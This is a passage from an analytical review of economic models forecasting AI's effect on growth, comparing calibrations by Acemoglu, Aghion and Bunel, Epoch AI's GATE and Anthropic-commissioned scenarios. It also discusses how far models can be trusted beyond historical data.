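Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding. They doubt that double-digit growth will follow soon, because it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation happens quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
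- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks and failures don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and technology advances explosively.

The first two restate the arguments about pace and the Baumol effect. The third is a useful addition, because growth models usually assume that somebody will buy whatever an economy can produce. A company that doubts it can sell a factory's output won't build the factory, however cheaply robots could run it.

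The condition about cyberattacks matters more in an economy with tight bottlenecks. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, takes an example from Jones and Tonetti in which firms automate tasks worth 1% of GDP. A tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks adds less than 1% to output, but a tenfold fall cuts output by 68% at first. That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.2, which Bayesian Investor reports from a later version of the paper. At 0.5, the same failure would cut output by only 8%. The lower elasticity may suit the first days after a breakdown, before anyone has found a workaround. A higher one seems more realistic over the decades that a growth forecast covers, because firms can redesign their work.

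Explosive progress in research looks less necessary than the others. In the example at the start of this section, automating three quarters of tasks in 20 years gives growth of 15% without any improvement in research. Moll and Imas are right that double-digit growth would be much harder to sustain without explosive research progress, but a fast enough spread of existing AI could produce such growth for a while.

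They stress that their baseline of 4 to 5% isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. The elasticity formula gives a rough idea of how much automation each growth rate requires. Suppose the elasticity is 0.3 and all growth in output per worker comes from moving people out of tasks that machines take over. Growth of 4.7% then requires machines to take over about 3.2% of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice the rate since 1950. Growth of 10% requires 6.7%, about four times the rate since 1950. The fastest industries that Jones and Tonetti measured, computers and software, averaged roughly 3 to 4%.

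## How past data enter models of AI's effect on growth

Theory provides a growth model's equations, but a forecaster also has to choose numbers to put in them. To estimate how fast AI will take over tasks, the forecaster needs values for how much work AI can do, how widely firms will use it and how much each use saves. Economists usually choose values that make the model match past data. This step, called calibration, is the standard way to combine history with theory.

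Since 2024, calibrated models have produced estimates ranging from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth above 20%. Most of this gap comes from the numbers the modellers put in and the effects they left out.

### One formula, two answers

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) has the simplest calculation, which uses Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.1%. The total TFP gain from AI is therefore the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving per task.

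Each of these has two parts. The share affected is the share of tasks that AI could help with, times the fraction of those where using it pays. The cost saving is the labour cost saved, times labour's share of the total cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets:

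| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20%, from ratings of the tasks that language models could speed up | 60%, from ratings of the abilities that jobs require |
| Fraction of those where AI pays | 23%, from a study of computer vision at current costs | 50%, from the same study, with computing getting 22% cheaper each year |
| Labour cost saved | 27%, from two trials | 40%, from three trials |
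| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Each input differs by a factor of three or less, but together the differences multiply to a factor of ten. The share of tasks AI could help with accounts for nearly half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about the second input. Keeping it at 23% for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper to use. If costs halved every year, the figure would be about 80%, according to the same study. The study also covers only computer vision, while most of the current excitement is about language models.

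The third input depends on which trials economists include and when the researchers measured the results. Customer service workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% after three. Acemoglu averaged the first figure with a 40% gain for analysts to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel averaged the later figure with the analysts' gain and a 56% gain for programmers to get 40%. Acemoglu had excluded the programmers because the trial tested too narrow a task. Using the least and most favourable values for every input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

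The formula also limits how large the estimate can be. If AI did every task and reduced labour costs to zero, TFP would rise by 57% using Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or about 4.6% a year over a decade, before counting any extra investment. Since this calculation could hardly produce explosive growth, a result far below it is not evidence against it. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it is least reliable for the large changes that people disagree about.

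The biggest omission is research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be too low because it leaves out AI's effect on the production of ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's paper more harshly, objecting that it claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. The objection is fair if people treat 0.07 points as a forecast of everything AI might do, but it doesn't affect the estimate of what cheaper tasks alone would add.

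Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect directly from history. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War, 3.1% between 1921 and 1932 as factories electrified, and 1.4% for the rest of the 1930s. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year before the computer boom, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, and 1.0% in the following decade. If AI resembles electrification or computers, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for about a decade.

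This method needs no guesses about tasks, but it assumes that AI will be as important as two technologies chosen because they raised productivity. It also attributes the whole rise to those technologies. These figures are compatible with Clancy's point that electricity and computers left US growth unchanged, because a rise that lasts a decade and then reverses barely affects a 150-year trend.

### What economists have measured since

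*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on newer, better data on AI use, starting with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In late 2025, tasks for which people used Claude substantially at work accounted for about 14% of US working time. This figure gives half weight to use that only assisted a worker. A Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI. Since those firms used it for few tasks, and only some of the time, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does about 10% of the work within the 14%, or 1.4% of all work by mid-2026. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%.

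The saving per task is less certain. Trials and data from leading firms suggest that AI makes people about 35 to 57% more productive at the tasks they use it for. An estimate from conversations with Claude suggests a fivefold gain, but this is likely too high for the average task because people probably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most.

The formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far if the saving is in the middle of the trial range, which is about half of Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade. The 10% figure is a judgement, but the comparison suggests that his 0.07 points a year is too low unless adoption soon stalls.

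Other recent estimates vary widely. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's Economic Index used the same framework with data on Claude's use and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, the economist Jonathan Haskel instead extends recent trends in software investment and estimates up to 1 point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe.

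Researchers must also choose how to define exposure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. The trials mostly tested assistants that answer or suggest, not agents that carry out whole projects. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, Alex Imas thinks it is too early for agents' effects to appear in the productivity figures.

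### From computing power to growth

Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel decide in advance how much work AI will do. Epoch AI's GATE model, which *GATE* (2025) describes in full, derives this from investment in a three-step loop:

1. Money buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software, which together determine the available computing power.
2. More computing power allows developers to train AI that can do more kinds of tasks, and to run more copies of it.
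3. AI, human workers and ordinary capital produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop chooses how much to invest, trading off consumption now against consumption later.

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a forecast that Epoch AI itself considers "extremely unlikely". The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of gross world product. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the large AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that.

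Epoch AI then added three frictions. Firms capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. Investors aren't sure that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to others, which is the most pessimistic possible assumption about bottlenecks. With all three frictions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

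Epoch AI takes this as a reason to think explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than it had expected. But even with the frictions, the model predicts far more AI investment than actually occurs. The first two together lower initial AI investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. Epoch AI suggests the world may be investing too little, but admits that the model may instead be wrong in ways investors can see.

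The investment error also affects the growth results, because such large investment helps automation spread fast in GATE. An economy that took half a century to reach 40% automation would grow by much less than 12% a year.

Epoch AI left frictions out of its default simulation because it worried that adding them until the forecast looked reasonable would amount to "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". The worry is justified, since if modellers stop adding frictions once growth falls to 3%, their result only confirms what they already believed. But leaving frictions out also affects the forecast, so the default isn't neutral. A better approach is to measure each friction separately, for example from records of how laid-off workers find new jobs, and to accept whatever growth rate follows.

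GATE's other numbers come from a wide variety of sources:

| Quantity | Default value | Source | Range considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of capital to output (the exponent on capital) | 0.35 | Estimates of capital's share of income | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | about 0.6 | Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US | about 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | Computing's share of world output, and automation from 1987 to 2017 | 5% to 20% |
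| Response of software progress to research spending (an exponent) | 0.14 | Mainly progress in the chess program Stockfish | 0.06 to 1 |
| Computing needed to train AI that can do every task | $10^{36.5}$ operations | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ |

The first row draws on long-standing economic statistics, but the last row doesn't describe any past economy, and its range covers a factor of 100 million. Epoch AI cites a trend in which training runs grow by a factor of 100,000 per decade. At that rate, this range alone represents 16 years of uncertainty about when full automation could arrive.

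The elasticity of 0.6 may be too high because it comes from estimates for capital and labour, not for tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for this reason in their calibration to US automation. Automating half of all tasks multiplies the effective supply of labour by almost 6 at most with an elasticity of 0.6, compared with 2.7 with an elasticity of 0.3. Epoch AI reports that growth usually accelerates sharply even with much tighter bottlenecks, but its conclusion that the Baumol effect is weak depends partly on the choice of 0.6.

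GATE also leaves out AI's effect on general technological progress, which would raise growth. In the model, AI can improve chips and software, but total factor productivity stays constant. Epoch AI explains that it left out general research because including it would often make output reach infinity in finite time, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

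Korinek and colleagues choose three possible paths for AI in the United States up to 2030, rather than predicting how capable it will be, and calculate what each would do to output, wages and employment. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an obvious interest in the subject. In their scenarios, AI can take over or assist with cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, but not physical work, and the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

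| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

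The TFP gains approximately follow Acemoglu's formula. The extreme scenario raises TFP by about 2.1% a year over six years. This is 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, almost entirely because the inputs differ.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher returns attract investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. Under this assumption, GDP in their extreme scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI. It would be 21% higher if the supply rose by only 1%, and 43% higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at the current return. No one has measured how the supply of capital responds to its rental price in an AI boom.

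The 15.4% is also growth in the final year only. GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year. Korinek and colleagues assume that both AI's abilities and its use follow S-shaped curves, so most of the growth comes near the end of the period. Growth of 15.4% is well below 30%, but it would exceed the 10% that Moll and Imas consider very unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

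Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. The value comes from work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. It is unclear whether that estimate applies to millions of separate tasks, some done by AI. Other estimates, also based on occupations, range from below 1 to above 1.

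The choice of elasticity matters little over this short period. Lowering it to 0.3 in the exact formula for TFP reduces the gain in the extreme scenario from 13.4% to about 12.6%. The elasticity matters most when AI makes some tasks almost free while others stay expensive, but even the extreme scenario only slightly more than doubles productivity at the affected tasks. The elasticity would matter much more in a forecast to 2050.

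The scenarios have no probabilities because they are meant to let people compare the effects of different assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three can yet be ruled out. All three start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and stay close together until after 2027, so current data can't show which is right. The values for 2030 are assumptions. Someone could attach probabilities to them, as some surveys of experts do for other scenarios, but would have to get those probabilities from outside the model.

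Even one source can support several assumptions. Korinek and colleagues base their figures on one group's ratings of what language models could do, taking 20% from the low end, 30% from the middle and 50% from near the high end. Acemoglu's 20% comes from an earlier version of that group's work.

In this model, research can't cause explosive growth. Research gets a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher than it would have been without AI. Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase of that size would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and only after decades. By 2030, the stock is just 0.6% higher.

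The larger stock of ideas then makes people more productive but doesn't improve AI or automate more tasks. This removes the feedback that causes a singularity in the models of Aghion and colleagues. Korinek and colleagues call the small effect of research "surprising", but it follows largely from these choices. They acknowledge that their estimate of the effect is probably a lower bound.

The extreme scenario may still depend on a research feedback loop, since Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page for general readers, says it would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues represent any such improvement as larger assumed productivity gains, so their model can show how faster AI progress would affect the economy but not whether that progress will happen. Several economists who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate AI's effect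 on technological progress. Others considered the extreme case more of a thought experiment than a scenario.

### What data from before AI can settle

Past data provide a good description of the economy that AI is entering. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, Epoch AI, and Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of output between 53.5% and 65%. Replacing one of these values with another would change a forecast by about a fifth, which is small compared with the differences above.

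The past is a less reliable guide to how people and firms will respond to AI. New technology has often created new work for people as well as automating old work. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the lost tasks over the next 30 years, so the historical rate depends on the period chosen. The modest scenario assumes that half of the automated tasks are replaced. The extreme scenario assumes that none are, which matches neither period but could still be right if AI can do the new tasks too.

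Some of the most important numbers in these models have no historical counterpart. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that also has autonomous AI agents. Across many simulations from 2025 to 2045, agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. The size of the difference depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support and how much people invest in computing. Economic history contains plenty of data on investment but none on how many agents a chip can support.

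More precise data from the early stages of AI wouldn't necessarily help. GATE, for example, represents investors' uncertainty with several possible curves relating computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but some later level off, perhaps at 30% of tasks, while one continues to 100%. Until AI reaches the point where they separate, every observation fits them all equally well, so investors can't tell which is correct.

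Epoch AI built GATE to study the effects of full automation, so it assumed that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The model's simulations can therefore inform forecasts of what would happen if AI could do every task, but they provide no evidence that it will be able to.

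## How far a model can be trusted outside past experience

An out-of-sample forecast applies a model to conditions that its builders never observed. Every forecast of explosive growth at the frontier is out-of-sample, because the frontier data all come from economies growing by about 2% a year. A model calibrated to match those data closely can still fail when growth is 20% a year. Clancy made this point at the start and end of his debate with Besiroglu.

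### Harmless simplifications

Clancy's argument has four steps, though the third is only implied:

1. The economy is too complicated to model in full, so economists simplify, and they try to choose simplifications that barely affect the result.
2. The further a model is from the conditions it was built to explain, the likelier it is that one of its simplifications starts to matter.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which one it will be.
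4. A model can therefore show that AI would raise growth, but not by how much.

A simplification that is harmless at 2% growth can change a forecast substantially when growth is much faster. Many growth models assume that people invest a fixed share of output. With diminishing returns to capital, that share doesn't affect long-run growth. But when machines do all the work, capital grows at the rate $sA - \delta$, so growth depends directly on the share invested, $s$. Suppose machines produce 1.75 times their own value each year and 5% of them wear out. The economy then grows by 30% a year if people invest 20% of output, but by only 12.5% if they invest 10%.

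It is less clear that nobody can tell which simplifications will fail. Two economists who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report named several candidates.

### What the reviewers found missing

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, calls 30% annual growth by 2100 "very unlikely" but gives no probability. One reason is the scale, since 25 years at that rate would make people about 700 times richer. Most of his other reasons are factors that growth models leave out.

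Equipment and politics could both limit how fast an economy grows. Replacing the horse with the aeroplane took airports, supply chains and new skills, and an economy that doubled every two and a half years would have to make changes like that repeatedly. Airlines and pilots would resist a technology that made their planes and skills worthless, and governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth.

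Jones also doubts that more machines always mean more output. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Much faster travel would require a new invention, and inventions depend on experiments as well as thought. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theory, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

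Davidson replied that AI could raise output a great deal before anyone rebuilt the infrastructure. Once an AI system was expert in medicine, law or teaching, people could run as many copies as they wanted. AI could also guide plumbers and factory workers through difficult jobs in real time. Political resistance might delay this, he argued, but if even one region allowed it, that region would grow so fast that others would copy it or be left behind.

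A century of 30% growth would multiply income 250 billion times, which Jones considers practically the same as a singularity. But he conceded that a limited period of such growth, "like a decade", seems more plausible. Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only a decade, and Davidson's requires even less.

The other reviewer asked whether people would keep working and investing once they were very rich. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, a worker who started at 21 would be about four times better off by 35, and might retire or work 15 hours a week. If people cut back their work and investment as fast as productivity rose, output wouldn't grow at all. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in GWP at about zero, even with AI that could replace people in every task, and the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20%.

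The point about working hours does not apply if machines do all the work, because output then no longer depends on how long people work. The reviewer accepted this in principle, but doubted that people would want ever more machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants. The share of output that people invest is therefore crucial, as the calculation above shows.

Davidson suggested that people would still pay for better health and governments for military power, and that poorer countries have a lot of catching up to do. The reviewer agreed that the demand for health may have no limit, and was open to productivity levelling off only at 100 or 1,000 times its present level. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate of zero, since productivity could grow at 30% a year for almost 18 years before it had risen a hundredfold.

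Economists can name some of the simplifications that might fail and estimate their effects. Simplifications nobody has thought of remain a problem, but they could push growth in either direction. The reviewers listed omitted factors that would slow growth, while Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out general research, which would speed it up.

### Direction and size

Jones and Davidson's exchange supports Clancy's view that models are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Both considered what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, using an elasticity of substitution that they took to be standard. Jones calculated that income would rise by 50%. Davidson, with an elasticity of two-thirds, calculated that output would quadruple. Davidson's figure leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, the same elasticity would give an eightfold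 rise. Over 20 years, the three gains would mean growth of about 2%, 7% and 11% a year.

The three calculations at least agree that AI would raise income, but models can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, ideas don't get harder to find, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. The 23-fold rise in US research effort since the 1930s should therefore have raised growth from around 2% to over 40%, but growth didn't rise.

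Clancy may therefore put too much trust in models' predictions about the direction of a change in growth. Models remain useful for conditional forecasts of its size. They can show how much people would have to invest, or how easily machines would have to replace workers, for growth to reach 30%. Economists can then look for evidence on those quantities.

### Steady growth on a knife-edge

The same doubts apply to models that predict steady growth. If AI could do most human work, a forecast of 2% growth would be as far outside past experience as a forecast of 30%. Many of these models have the added problem that they produce steady growth only if one parameter has an exact value, a requirement economists call a knife-edge condition.

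A single equation is enough to show how it works:

$$\dot X = aX^{\phi}$$

Here $X$ could be technology, capital or skills, depending on the model. If $\phi$ is exactly 1, $X$ grows at a constant rate forever. If $\phi$ is even slightly higher, growth accelerates until $X$ becomes infinite, and if $\phi$ is slightly lower, growth fades towards zero. In the table, growth starts at 2% a year in each case.

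| $\phi$ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | Fades towards zero |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.7% | Fades towards zero |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | Infinite $X$ after 500 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | – | Infinite $X$ after 100 years |

There is usually no good reason to expect exactly 1. When $X$ is technology, better tools make research easier, but the easy discoveries run out. Davidson argues that these effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and the economist Robert Solow criticized one such model for relying on that kind of luck.

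Models with several inputs have the same problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives an example in which capital produces both goods and research. Let $\alpha$ be the exponent on capital in production, and let $r$ be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research input rises by 1%. Growth is steady only if $r + \alpha$ is exactly 1. It is hyperbolic if the sum is any higher and gradually slows if the sum is any lower.

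In 2007, Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of models needs a knife-edge condition to produce steady growth. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec 2010) extended the proof to almost any smooth growth path that a modeller chooses in advance. If a model's equations produce exactly the chosen path, adding a tiny constant to one of them means that the path no longer satisfies the equations, so models that produce the path always have near neighbours that don't. Growiec also showed that adding a tiny term to a model that predicts unlimited growth can make output infinite at a finite date, or keep it below a ceiling forever.

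The theorem covers accelerating growth as well as steady growth, so it isn't evidence for an explosion. It also applies to so many models that a knife-edge condition can hardly be a fatal flaw. Growiec offers three interpretations and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps economists should care only about limited periods, or knife-edge conditions may be a poor way to criticise models. The most radical interpretation is that every model designed to reproduce economy-wide trends is flawed, and that economists should start from data on individual people and firms instead.

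For forecasts to 2100, the table supports looking at limited periods. With $\phi$ at 0.9 or 1.1, growth is still between 1.7% and 2.5% after a century. Growiec warns that other small changes to a model could take effect much sooner, but the equation's behaviour after 500 years isn't a reason to reject its predictions for the next 50 years.

Some process might also keep growth steady without luck. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again. In one by Pietro Peretto, investment in research would make growth explode if new firms didn't keep entering the market and spreading that investment more thinly. Davidson finds neither model fully convincing, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling and Peretto's model implies that a ban on new firms would eventually make output infinite.

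Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models, which predict that economic growth will slow as population growth does. He cites one projection that growth per person will average just 0.45% a year to 2100. The steady trend in frontier growth is better supported by its long record than by theory, but he still gives about a 25% chance that growth stays near 2% until 2100, in case some unknown process is keeping it steady.

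### When many models agree

Comparing models that simplify in different ways can help guard against a hidden simplification. Davidson's finding that growth explodes once machines can replace workers holds in a wide range of models, including some where technology comes from research and others where it improves at a rate set outside the model. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, which has no separate research, workers become more productive as a by-product of building more machines. If robots could do every job in that model, doubling the number of machines would more than double output, so growth would accelerate.

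Economists designed many of these models to explain ordinary growth, so they didn't choose the simplifications to produce explosive growth. The agreement among the models is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one theory of where technology comes from.

The fact that many models produce the same result is not evidence for the assumptions they share. Growth accelerates in these models only if machines can replace workers very effectively. Most of the models also assume that people keep investing a large part of output, and many treat output as a single good that people never tire of. The reviewers' objections about demand and investment therefore apply to many of the models.

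Small changes to some of the models also change their predictions. In a model by Robert Lucas, growth comes from people's increasing skills. Adding robots that can do all the work makes growth explode, as long as their abilities keep improving. But if production also needs even a little of some fixed input, such as land, growth rises only once, to a higher steady rate.

### Models that end in infinity

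Some models of explosive growth predict infinite output by a certain date, which is impossible. Solow objected that predicting a quantity will eventually pass every limit is very different from predicting it will do so by a particular date.

Davidson answers that scientific theories often work only within a certain range. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light but works well for slower objects. Physical limits will end any acceleration eventually, but we can't infer from this whether growth will reach 30% first.

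Output can stay finite on every date even if the growth rate rises without limit. Growiec points out that Solow overlooked this.

The comparison with Newton shows that an impossible endpoint doesn't discredit everything a model predicts before it. But physicists know at what speeds Newton's mechanics goes wrong because they have measurements at high speeds and a better theory. Economists have no data on 30% growth in a frontier economy and no agreed theory to replace the ones they are extrapolating, so they don't know at what growth rates their models fail.

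### The record of long-run forecasts

Modern growth theory began with the work of Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946, so no century-long forecast from a modern growth model has come due. Checking old forecasts would be a good way to find out how far to trust these models, but we can't yet do that for forecasts a century ahead.

Statistical models can at least provide estimates of how uncertain their forecasts are. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) uses data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to forecast output for the next 100 years. Combining the countries made the forecasts more precise than treating each one separately, but the range of possible paths was still very wide. This is evidence against confident forecasts of any kind, although it doesn't show how often past forecasts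 were wrong, because the range is itself an estimate from the model.

Forecasts of acceleration and forecasts of steady growth both fail some checks against known data. Romer's model and the hyperbolic curves predicted accelerations that did not happen, and a forecast of steady growth made in 1750 would have missed the industrial revolution.

### Doubt widens a forecast

If we can't use models to determine the size of AI's effect, the effect could be larger or smaller than they predict. Distrusting a model is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, but not always a reason to expect slower growth.

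Davidson's changes to Roodman's hyperbolic model give an example. Roodman's version predicts far faster growth today than the world actually has, so Davidson made growth in each period depend partly on growth in the period before. The two versions give these dates for growth first reaching 30%:

| Model | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's | 2043 | 2034 to 2065 |
| Davidson's version | 2082 | 2035 to 2870 |

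The median date becomes about 40 years later and the late end of the range eight centuries later, while the early end hardly changes. The model's probability of explosive growth by 2100 is now much lower, but still above 50%.

Doubting a growth model can raise or lower a forecaster's probability of explosive growth, depending on which model they trusted to begin with. Someone who fully trusts a model of steady growth gives 30% growth practically no chance, so doubting that model can only raise the estimate. Someone who is nearly certain of an explosion because of the machine-economy equations should become less confident after doubting them. Clancy's argument from simplifications therefore can't justify a probability as low as 10 to 20% without other evidence, such as the case for bottlenecks.

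### If reasoning is weak, AI may be too

Clancy closes with another reason for a low estimate. Growth models use reasoning and a little data to predict an unfamiliar world. If reasoning is powerful enough to do this accurately, machines with far more intelligence could use it to transform the world. But if the models fail because reasoning is weak, AI is probably also weaker than people expect, and growth is more likely to be slower than predicted.

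The argument is partly right. More intelligence helps less when progress depends on facts that nobody has collected yet, as in Jones's example of the particle collider.

But people can change an economy without being able to predict it. The people who built steam engines helped create the economy of 1900, though they couldn't have predicted it. They could build an engine, watch it fail and improve the next one, whereas someone forecasting the economy of 2100 can't try again after seeing the result. AI systems doing research could learn from their failures much as the engine builders did, and Besiroglu expects them to run many experiments at once.

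Clancy's argument also assumes that AI's effect would come mostly from superior reasoning. In the growth models, the effect comes mostly from the number of AI workers, because people could build them much faster than they can raise children. A billion AI workers could greatly increase output even if they were no better at reasoning or predicting the future than today's engineers and nurses.

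## Whether a possibility may be set aside until it has been formally modelled

If growth models can't be trusted at 20% growth, forecasters might ignore explosive growth until somebody builds a better model. Ignoring it could mean giving it a negligible probability, leaving it out of the central forecast, or not preparing for it, which are separate decisions. For example, a homeowner who expects no fire this year but still buys insurance has left fire out of the central forecast, but has prepared for it and given it more than a negligible probability.

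### What each decision requires

Leaving explosive growth out of a central forecast is the easiest to justify, because another outcome only has to be more likely. Clancy, who gives explosive growth a 10 to 20% chance if AI can do most human work, can reasonably leave it out of a single best guess. But an unlikely outcome can still change an average substantially. Suppose there is a 15% chance that output grows by 20% a year for a decade and an 85% chance that it grows by 2%. The most likely result is an economy 1.2 times its present size, while the average is almost twice its present size.

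Giving explosive growth a negligible probability requires much more, and a model can't justify it alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why, using catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, for which scientists often calculate tiny risks. Such a calculation gives the probability of an event, $p$, only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If there is a chance $f$ that the argument is flawed, and the event has probability $q$ in that case, the full probability is

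$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same formula applies to growth. Suppose a model of steady growth rules out an explosion, but has a 10% chance of failing once AI can do most work, and growth explodes in 10% of the cases where it fails. The probability of an explosion is then 1%. For that probability to be one in a million, the model's chance of failing would have to be one in 100,000. Ord and colleagues infer from retraction rates that at least one in a thousand biomedical papers has a serious flaw, and perhaps one in a hundred. Even compared with the lower rate, the growth model would have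 to be a hundred times more reliable than a biomedical paper, which is hard to believe.

Preparing for an event is worthwhile if the chance of the event, multiplied by what preparation would save if it happened, exceeds what preparation costs. A 1% chance therefore justifies spending up to 1% of the possible saving. Even a likely event isn't worth preparing for if preparation wouldn't help.

### Besiroglu on watertight models

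Besiroglu argued that past accelerations and catch-up growth mean people should assess the case for about 20% growth in gross world product on its merits, rather than ignore it "until we have very strong watertight models of the economic effects of AI". Someone could accept this, examine the arguments and still put the probability of such growth at 1%. Clancy had not proposed ignoring the possibility, so Besiroglu's point does little to settle their dispute. It is a stronger objection to someone who puts the probability near zero without looking at the arguments.

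Besiroglu's closing statement goes further. It lists "a lack of devastating counterarguments" among the reasons not to be confident that growth won't explode, which moves some of the burden onto sceptics. Clancy moves it back by calling many of Besiroglu's answers speculative. Clancy names five things nobody knows:

- whether AI can learn much from experiments run in parallel
- whether it can design far more efficient experiments
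- whether simulations can replace experiments
- whether the prospect of riches will lead governments to relax regulations
- whether AI will weaken workers' political power

Clancy thinks one path through these unknowns leads to explosive growth, but that most paths don't.

How much this matters depends on how many of the five have to turn out as Besiroglu expects. If each independently has a 70% chance of doing so and growth needs all five, the chance of that growth is 17%, close to Clancy's own estimate. If any three are enough, it is 84%. The first three are partly substitutes, since each is a way to get results faster, so requiring all five seems too strict.

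### Cowen's request for a model

The best-known demand for a formal model came in a debate about human extinction rather than growth. In spring 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, was disputing the claim that AI might wipe out humanity. *Where's the foom?*, a post by someone who went looking for a scientific risk assessment of AI, quotes Cowen asking for a refereed paper in a leading science journal that has "a formal model or calibration of some sort" and shows that the risk is fairly high.

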